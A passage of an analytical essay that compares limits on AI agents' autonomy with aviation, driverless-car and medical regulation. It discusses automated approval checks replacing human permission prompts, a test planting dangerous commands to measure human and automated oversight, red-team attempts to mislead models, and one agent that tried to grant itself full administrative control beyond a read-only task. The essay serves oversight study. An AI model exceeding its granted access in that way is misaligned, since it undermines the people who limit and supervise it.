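That is plausible, but the people with 750 sessions were unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 by February had averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more permissive from the start. The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They mostly seem to have interrupted to keep the work on track, and the study does not measure how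 often they prevented harm.

The agent's longest runs got longer too. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though that figure then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the operating scope widened mainly for a small minority of very long tasks.

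Anthropic argues that models could handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The length of runs rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

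The staff figures are the most persuasive part of this argument. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for a task that might take the agent 40 minutes, so Anthropic accepts that the estimate isn't directly comparable with the length of a run. A 50% success rate also means half the attempts fail. METR tested the model where failure had no real consequences, but a customer has to consider what the agent might delete or send when it goes wrong. People who give an agent less independence than it could use may be sensibly waiting for evidence about its failures.

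Anthropic also studied a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where a person would also find mistakes harder to spot. Claude estimated these percentages, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

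### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. On 22 October the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. Large organisations could at first choose when to switch, but Anthropic planned to change their default too.

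The old system of permission prompts had largely stopped working. Users approved 97% of the prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. About 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. Most prompts concerned harmless actions, so a high approval rate was unsurprising, but Anthropic suspected that many people were approving prompts without reading them.

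People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and comes up only occasionally, while a busy developer may have to approve hundreds of commands a day. Asking less often, about larger decisions, might therefore have made human review more effective. Anthropic compared auto mode with the way people actually used the prompts, which doesn't show how it would compare with a better system of asking.

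Auto mode also has commercial appeal. Among business customers, adopters completed about 25% more code changes. If the whole difference came from no longer waiting for approval, waiting must previously have taken 20% of working time, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. But teams that were already fast may be quicker to try a new feature, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, the move to auto mode fits Gwern's prediction that operators will drop human approval once its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

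### 1,053 testers and a dangerous command

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

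The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a human and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%. Adding the human to the automated check would have made almost no difference. Human review alone let 910 dangerous commands through, compared with 116 for the check. An agent in auto mode would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through, and a 25% increase in output is far short of that.

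The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product, and it used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% may not apply to subtler mistakes.

But the testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They stopped about 17% early on and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout. The same decline seems likely at work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is ample time for their attention to lapse.

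Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

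Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attempts to mislead Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks turned off, the same models still resisted all but 0.09% of attempts on average. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which supports better judgment as a source of safety more than it supports any particular limit. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than 720 different scenarios would be.

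Switching to auto mode probably improved safety for the typical user who approves nearly everything. It certainly adds protection for people who previously ran the agent with no checks, if they accept the new default. Engineers who read each command before approving it have less to gain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Premise 4 holds up fairly well here for the company, which spent several months testing before it changed the default, but poorly for the customers. Many of them had already turned off the checks, and Anthropic had not yet published its findings, so the findings could not have guided that choice.

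### Asking permission and lacking access

An agent that must ask before acting keeps all its access, and a person decides whether each action goes ahead. An environment limit removes the access. Suppose a shop uses an agent to update the prices on its website. If the agent has an administrator's account and must ask before each change, the customer records are safe only while somebody reads the prompts. With an account that can only edit prices, the agent cannot touch those records even when nobody is supervising it.

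When Anthropic replaced the block on financial sites in its Chrome extension with a request for permission, it turned an environment limit into a requirement to ask. Its change to Claude Code mainly moved approval from a person to software, without necessarily changing the agent's files and accounts. Anthropic was using better automated judgment to relax a limit, which is the reverse of the substitution claim.

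The company's own use of Claude Code illustrates how the two kinds of limit could work together. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The automated check detected the mismatch. But the agent could attempt this only because its account apparently had permission to grant such roles. An account with narrower permissions would have prevented the mistake even if the check had failed.

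Removing an agent's access also prevents it from doing legitimate work that needs that access. The shop's agent, for example, could not answer a customer who asked why an old order was cheaper. Nobody knows in advance which access a general-purpose agent will need, so people tend to grant broad access and rely on the agent to ask before using it. The Medicare breach showed that a narrow task description is no substitute for removing access.

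Someone other than the user can also set the limit. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators restrict the Chrome extension to a list of approved sites, and recommends this for organisations with sensitive data. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent off for enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. Employees cannot lift these limits themselves. A person who buys an agent for private use has no administrator, so whoever wants the task finished also decides how much checking to accept.

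### What outsiders can check

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about the safety of their agents than most developers. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of its 30 products and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. These were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and its coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and one Google product.

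The index grades independence by how much the user still has to do. At level 1 the user operates the system, at level 4 the user only approves actions, and at level 5 the user only observes. These levels are unrelated to the ones for cars. The browser agents were at levels 4 and 5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene partway through a task. ChatGPT agent had features of several levels. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, it needed the user's input for certain actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, but could sometimes continue if the user did not answer a question.

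Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so they would have missed any tests that developers ran but did not publish. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. For most of these products, outsiders cannot tell whether premise 4 is true.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a "widening gap" between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation. The index is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is widening, because the index is a snapshot from December 2025 and only nine of its 45 kinds of information are unchanged from the previous edition.

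### Demand for agents with one job

Many businesses do not want an agent that takes on tasks nobody specified in advance. Of the 30 products in the index, 13 are platforms for automating a company's own business processes, typically by placing an agent inside a workflow that somebody has designed. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so the true share of narrow products is higher. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's study of autonomy, found that the agents companies run tend to be simple and supervised by people.

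Anthropic's figures on loosened permissions come mostly from programmers, who may not be typical. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in its study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that other industries have barely started using agents. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it and can often restore the previous version if it fails. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so Anthropic expects that trust could develop more slowly there.

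An agent with a narrow task is not necessarily closely supervised. People design the steps of a business workflow by hand, but the index puts these agents at levels 3 to 5 once the workflow is running. An insurer might let an agent settle small claims for broken windscreens without asking anyone. It would give the agent access to the claims database, a price list and a payment system with a cap of $500. Like a driverless truck in a fenced mine, the agent can do all its work within these limits, so the insurer loses nothing by leaving out a web browser.

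## Limits held by regulators, courts and certifiers

The users and companies that loosened the permissions of AI agents expected to gain from doing so. An outside body with no share in the revenue is harder to persuade, which is probably the best reply to the argument that commercial pressure weakens limits. From 1953, US regulators kept twin-engine airliners within about an hour's flight of an airport. Manufacturers and airlines pressed for longer routes, and in the 1980s the regulators allowed them in steps, each of which depended on the measured rate of engine failure. If other limits worked this way, premise 4, that limits widen no faster than the evidence of safety justifies, could be true even in a highly competitive industry.

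### An hour from the nearest airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if both fail it can only glide. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of the rules for such planes, reports that aircraft piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours in 1952. In 1953, regulators confined airliners with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the plane's speed with one engine out. Three-engine planes became exempt in 1964, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

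If a plane's two engines fail independently, each r times per hour, then one or the other fails 2r times per hour. If the nearest airport is T hours away, the remaining engine has a chance of about rT of failing before the plane lands. Double failures therefore happen about 2r²T times per hour. With r at 1/4,000 and T at one hour, that is once in 8 million hours, which matches DeSantis's figure. A fleet of 200 planes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect one every 16 years. Because the formula squares r, a plane whose engines fail half as often can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

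Jet engines were much more reliable than piston engines, and by the early 1980s Boeing was selling a twin-engine jet, the 767, with the range to cross the Atlantic. DeSantis puts the cost of a flight from St Louis to Paris at $56,000 for a four-engine 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 for a 767 with 190. The 767 cost slightly more per seat ($158 against $151), but an airline had to find only about half as many passengers. That would let it fly directly between smaller cities, but the 60-minute rule was an obstacle.

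When Boeing asked the FAA to relax the rule in 1980, the agency's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water. Helms worried less about the engines than about the systems they power. A plane on one engine has to fly lower, where ice forms, and the remaining engine must keep the wings clear of ice while also running the electrical and hydraulic systems. Boeing added a fourth generator to the 767 and proposed equipment that could suppress a cargo fire throughout the longest diversion. Helms had reportedly changed his mind by the time he left office in January 1984. His refusal had led Boeing to make the aircraft safer, which four more years of flying the original design would not have done.

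### 120 minutes, then 180

The FAA had already allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean in 1977, where airports were plentiful and the weather was mild. It introduced a process for approving 120 minutes in June 1985 and 180 minutes in December 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the regulation that later replaced this guidance, gives the engine shutdown rate required at each step. The last column below applies the formula above, which assumes that failures are independent and that every hour of a flight is spent at the farthest permitted distance from an airport.

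| | Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected double failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 rule | 60 minutes | No maximum (about 0.25 in practice) | One per 8 million flight-hours |
| 1985 approval | 120 minutes | About 0.05 | One per 100 million |
| 1988 approval | 180 minutes | 0.02 | One per 420 million |

The permitted distance tripled while the calculated risk fell by a factor of about 50. The FAA also wanted about 250,000 engine-hours of service from each combination of aircraft and engine. A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would produce five shutdowns in that time, and a rate of 0.05 would produce twelve or thirteen, so the trial was long enough to show roughly which standard an engine met. The airline normally needed a year's experience with the combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before it could fly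 180. The FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the current regulations, still contains the 250,000 hours and the rate of 0.05.

Engines can fail together from a single cause. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion mistake, lost both engines and glided to a former air base. Two more engines would not have helped. The FAA therefore requires special procedures when an airline does the same maintenance on both engines. Since 2007 it has also required newly approved designs to give an alert when fuel runs too low to reach the destination.

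Long flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The engine shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the lowest rate the FAA had once thought possible. In March 2003, a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other and landed safely in Hawaii. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no long twin-engine flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That conclusion excludes crashes he attributes to other causes, such as pilot error.

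Airlines could get the ocean routes only by making their engines more reliable, so the limit gave them a commercial reason to improve safety. They also found that reliability saved money. At an industry seminar in 1991, airline staff put the average cost of an engine shutdown at $850,000, more than the estimated $639,000 an airline earned from a plane in a year. An operator that sets its own limits can open the new routes first and improve the engines later.

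The FAA was still susceptible to pressure, though. In 1987, a study it had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that nobody had clearly stated how the agency assessed the risk. The study added that strong headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, beyond the time the fire equipment was designed for. The FAA at first resisted releasing the study to the pilots' union. In January 1988, three 767s diverted within four days because of engine trouble, and the next month the agency's new head announced that it would speed up work on the 180-minute rule. Lobbying seems to have affected the timetable more than the standard, since the maximum shutdown rate allowed for 180 minutes was less than half the rate for 120.

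Boeing later won a bigger concession from the FAA, which agreed in 1995 to let airlines fly the new 777 up to 180 minutes from an airport from its first day in service. Boeing had first run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and flown eight three-hour diversions on a single engine. European regulators initially offered only 120 minutes. The 777 went on to have an excellent record, which DeSantis attributes to the industry's experience with jet engines. Manufacturers had introduced new ones many times, so they knew which tests would reproduce the problems of real service.

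Boeing's 787 used a large lithium-ion battery, a relatively unfamiliar component in airliners. The FAA set special conditions for it in 2007, but in January 2013 two of the batteries failed within nine days, one of them in a fire on the ground in Boston. Regulators grounded all 50 of the planes then in service. The 787 returned to service in April with a redesigned battery inside a steel box that vented outside the aircraft, although investigators had still not found the cause of the failures. The certifiers could accept containment in place of an explanation because engineers could work out the worst damage a burning battery would do to the box.

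### Whether anyone can count bad judgment

Engine shutdowns are easy to count because the regulations define them and the crew notices them, and airlines know how many hours their engines have run. A single shutdown is also rarely a disaster, so the FAA can measure the rate of single failures without waiting for a double failure.

An engine also works much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic. The FAA counts shutdowns across the worldwide fleet, including planes that never fly far from an airport, so airlines could collect evidence for ocean flights while staying within the old limit. Driving software can behave differently in a new setting, and Waymo's excellent record on city streets did not predict how its cars would handle freeway roadworks.

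Even engine shutdown rates can be misleading when a fleet is small. In the FAA's example, an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft flies 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 hours for the next twelve months, above a limit of 0.01. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an approval because of the rate alone. It asks the airline to investigate the cause, and it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval if it finds a systematic problem.

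Failures of judgment are harder to count because somebody has to decide what the right action would have been. A driverless taxi that stops for a plastic bag may be taking a reasonable precaution or may have misidentified the bag. The system often doesn't log such an event as a mistake, and its developer may change the software before there are enough cases to draw conclusions.

Some failures of judgment are easy to count, such as a car entering a closed lane. For software agents, a tester can plant a dangerous command and count how often a person or an automated check stops it, as Anthropic did with its coding agent. But this covers only the mistakes that testers thought of. Software agents can accumulate operating hours quickly, since 100,000 people using an agent for 20 hours a week would produce 250,000 hours in less than a day. Yet nobody would know how many serious mistakes those hours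 contained, as the slow discovery of the Medicare breach suggests.

### Keeping the second pilot

Regulators can also refuse a change because nobody can measure its safety well enough. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. A later step might be one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed an EU-funded research project on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. It concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

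The main concerns about having one pilot fly while the other sleeps were that the lone pilot could fall ill or asleep with nobody watching, that the pilots could not cross-check each other, and that the resting pilot would be groggy after waking. The lone pilot's toilet breaks were another concern. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes simulator tests in which the sleeping pilot had to return early because something had gone wrong. Crews reported difficulty working as a team again. In another experiment, most participants struggled to keep to the waiting period meant to let the grogginess pass. Earlier studies suggested that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

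There was fairly little evidence of danger. The tests did not show that grogginess made crews perform worse after an early return, and one of the experiments had few participants. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that were supposed to help the lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well these would work. However, the two-pilot rule stays in place until somebody shows that the alternative is as safe. EASA therefore did not have to prove that the proposal was dangerous, and the missing evidence was a problem for the companies that wanted the change.

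Pilots' organisations welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the finding could not be clearer, according to FLYER. The international federation, IFALPA, argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot. Both represent people whose jobs are at stake. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says the pause followed strong opposition from unions. AFM expected Airbus to continue its research.

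EASA has not yet decided whether to allow reduced-crew operations. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027. Manufacturers can meanwhile develop cockpits that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and EASA wants data on these cockpits from normal two-pilot flights. Companies thus collect the evidence while the old safeguard is still in place, as airlines did when they proved their engines close to airports. If one pilot would be safe enough, airlines and passengers are paying for an unnecessary second pilot until EASA decides.

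### A limit that Tesla declined to set

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that Tesla had not designed for roads with cross traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, recommended in 2017 that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not do so. After a similar crash in 2019, the board recorded Tesla's position that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it.

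The board's recommendations are not binding. Tesla also did not need a permit to sell Autopilot, so no regulator had a chance to refuse one. The limit was feasible, since General Motors was already selling a hands-free system that worked only on highways the company had mapped.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

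Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that the company had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

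Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Chamber and other business groups asked that court to throw out the verdict, objecting to a duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensation.

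The business groups reasonably worry that juries will use hindsight to decide how cars should have been designed. But if a company had to restrict its system only after most rivals had done so, each could wait for the others. A verdict like this one gives a company a reason to restrict its system before its rivals do.

Liability is slow, however. The verdict came more than six years after the crash and nearly eight years after the board's recommendation, and Tesla sold millions of cars in the meantime. Liability also works best when the harm is easy to trace, as when a car hits two people at the roadside.

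### California's new rules

Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit but could not order anything milder, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars began to block fire engines in 2023, the department could only ask the company to halve its fleet. A regulator may hesitate to act if its only sanction is to shut down a company's operations.

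The regulations that took effect from April 2026 let the department restrict a company's fleet size, area, types of road, speed, hours or weather, or require a person in the car. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data showing how it has fixed the problem. The November order that barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it to drive in cities is a restriction of this kind.

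California also requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they begin commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The state tightened its procedure while opening a new market, since it had previously banned driverless heavy trucks.

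Fifty thousand miles of driving is little evidence of safety. At Waymo's estimate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, a human driver would have about a 17% chance of an injury crash over that distance. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance of completing it without one. The requirement can screen out immature systems, but it is far less demanding than what the FAA required of engines. The department also wants a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, but the value of that check depends heavily on how critically its staff read the argument.

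Local emergency officials can now set a limit themselves by sending a company an electronic geofence, for example around a fire. The company must then direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes and keep others out. This responds to episodes like the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. But a car that has stopped because it cannot interpret the scene may not be able to leave within two minutes either, so even this limit depends partly on the car's software or on a remote assistant.

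The most useful change may be the reporting requirements. Companies must report total mileage, system failures and every case in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. During testing they must also report sudden braking on faster roads. The department can use these data to compare failure rates across companies, as the FAA has long been able to do for engines. The rules on traffic violations are weaker. A police officer can write a notice when a driverless car breaks the law, but the company is responsible for passing it on to the department, and the notice carries no specified penalty.

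### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a medical AI whose operating scope widens in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of products applied to the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews each decision afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

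The drug list limits the damage, much as the airline's cap on refunds did, because a poorly chosen cream is unlikely to do lasting harm. The thresholds are a weaker safeguard. If the AI makes no serious mistake with 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to 0.6%, which may be good enough for acne but would be alarming for blood thinners. The published thresholds also specify only a number of patients, whereas the FAA asked for both a number of hours and a maximum failure rate. A patient count shows how much experience a system has had, but somebody still has to decide whether it performed well.

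Utah could set these terms because prescribing already requires a licence. Licensing bodies in other professions and industries could limit AI in the same way. Office agents typically do work that needs no licence, such as reconciling invoices or reorganising a company's files, so no regulator requires their scope to widen in stages.

### Power to block an AI model

There is no permit like the FAA's for general-purpose AI models, and, as Khlaaf argued, such a model has too many possible uses to assess together. A regulator could still decide whether a company may release a model, but it would be hard to make release conditional on a failure rate because the failures differ from one use to the next.

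Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who has to act first:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is closest to the aviation system.
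- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government step in but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under a similar rule in aviation, EASA would have had to prove that flying with a lone pilot was dangerous, and its evidence would probably not have been enough. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic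 said it would rewrite that part. Overriding state laws could matter a great deal, because states have set many of the existing limits. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

The federal government has already blocked models without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an arrangement that is voluntary on paper but works like licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about its testing framework. Airlines knew which shutdown rate they had to reach and could invest in reaching it, whereas an AI company that does not know the standard has more reason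 to invest in good relations with the administration.

Companies can also look for a more permissive regulator. Before the FAA relaxed its rule, foreign airlines were already flying twin-engine Airbus jets across the North Atlantic under a looser international guideline. Pony.ai, a driverless car company, twice lost its California permit, later moved its operations out of the state and now runs them in China. When a driverless taxi company leaves a state, its cars no longer drive there, but an AI model released in one country can be used almost anywhere.

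### Why some limits lasted

The cases differ in how easily anyone could count failures, whether an outside body had to agree beforehand, and how many parties controlled the limit:

| | Countable failures | Outside approval needed | Who operated it | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine ocean flights | Yes | Yes | Five airlines on the North Atlantic in late 1986 | Widened as engines improved |
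| One pilot during cruise | Few | Yes | No airline yet | Held |
| Driverless taxis in California | Some | Yes | Mainly Waymo | Widened, then cut back |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Some | No | Every owner who used it | Never set |
| General-purpose agents | Few | Rarely | Millions of users | Loosened by makers and users |

An outside body's power to refuse approval seems to matter most in limiting operating scope. Of the three limits that needed outside approval, one held, one widened as engines improved and one tightened again after failures. Tesla needed no approval and never set a limit for Autopilot. EASA could hold its limit without a good count of failures because it only had to find the evidence insufficient. A regulator that wants to approve a wider scope needs a type of failure it can count. Otherwise it must either keep refusing indefinitely or trust the company's judgment. California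 let Waymo's cars onto freeways with mileage and crash reports but no established measure of how well they recognised roadworks.

A regulator can more practically refuse permission when there are few operators. In 1985 the FAA could put eleven of its people on the first long flight by a twin-engine aircraft to watch the engine readings. No agency could monitor every Tesla owner or coding agent user that closely, so regulators would have to regulate the makers instead. If anyone can download a model's weights, even its maker cannot restore a limit that a user has removed.

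Liability supports the other features but is a poor replacement for them. It gave Tesla a reason to reconsider, years after two people were hit. It helps explain why aircraft makers wanted strict rules to succeed. DeSantis notes that a 1979 crash badly damaged the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's reputation, and that Boeing had more to lose from an unsafe twin-engine aircraft than it could gain by selling one early. An AI company that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes would have a similar reason to want somebody to count them.
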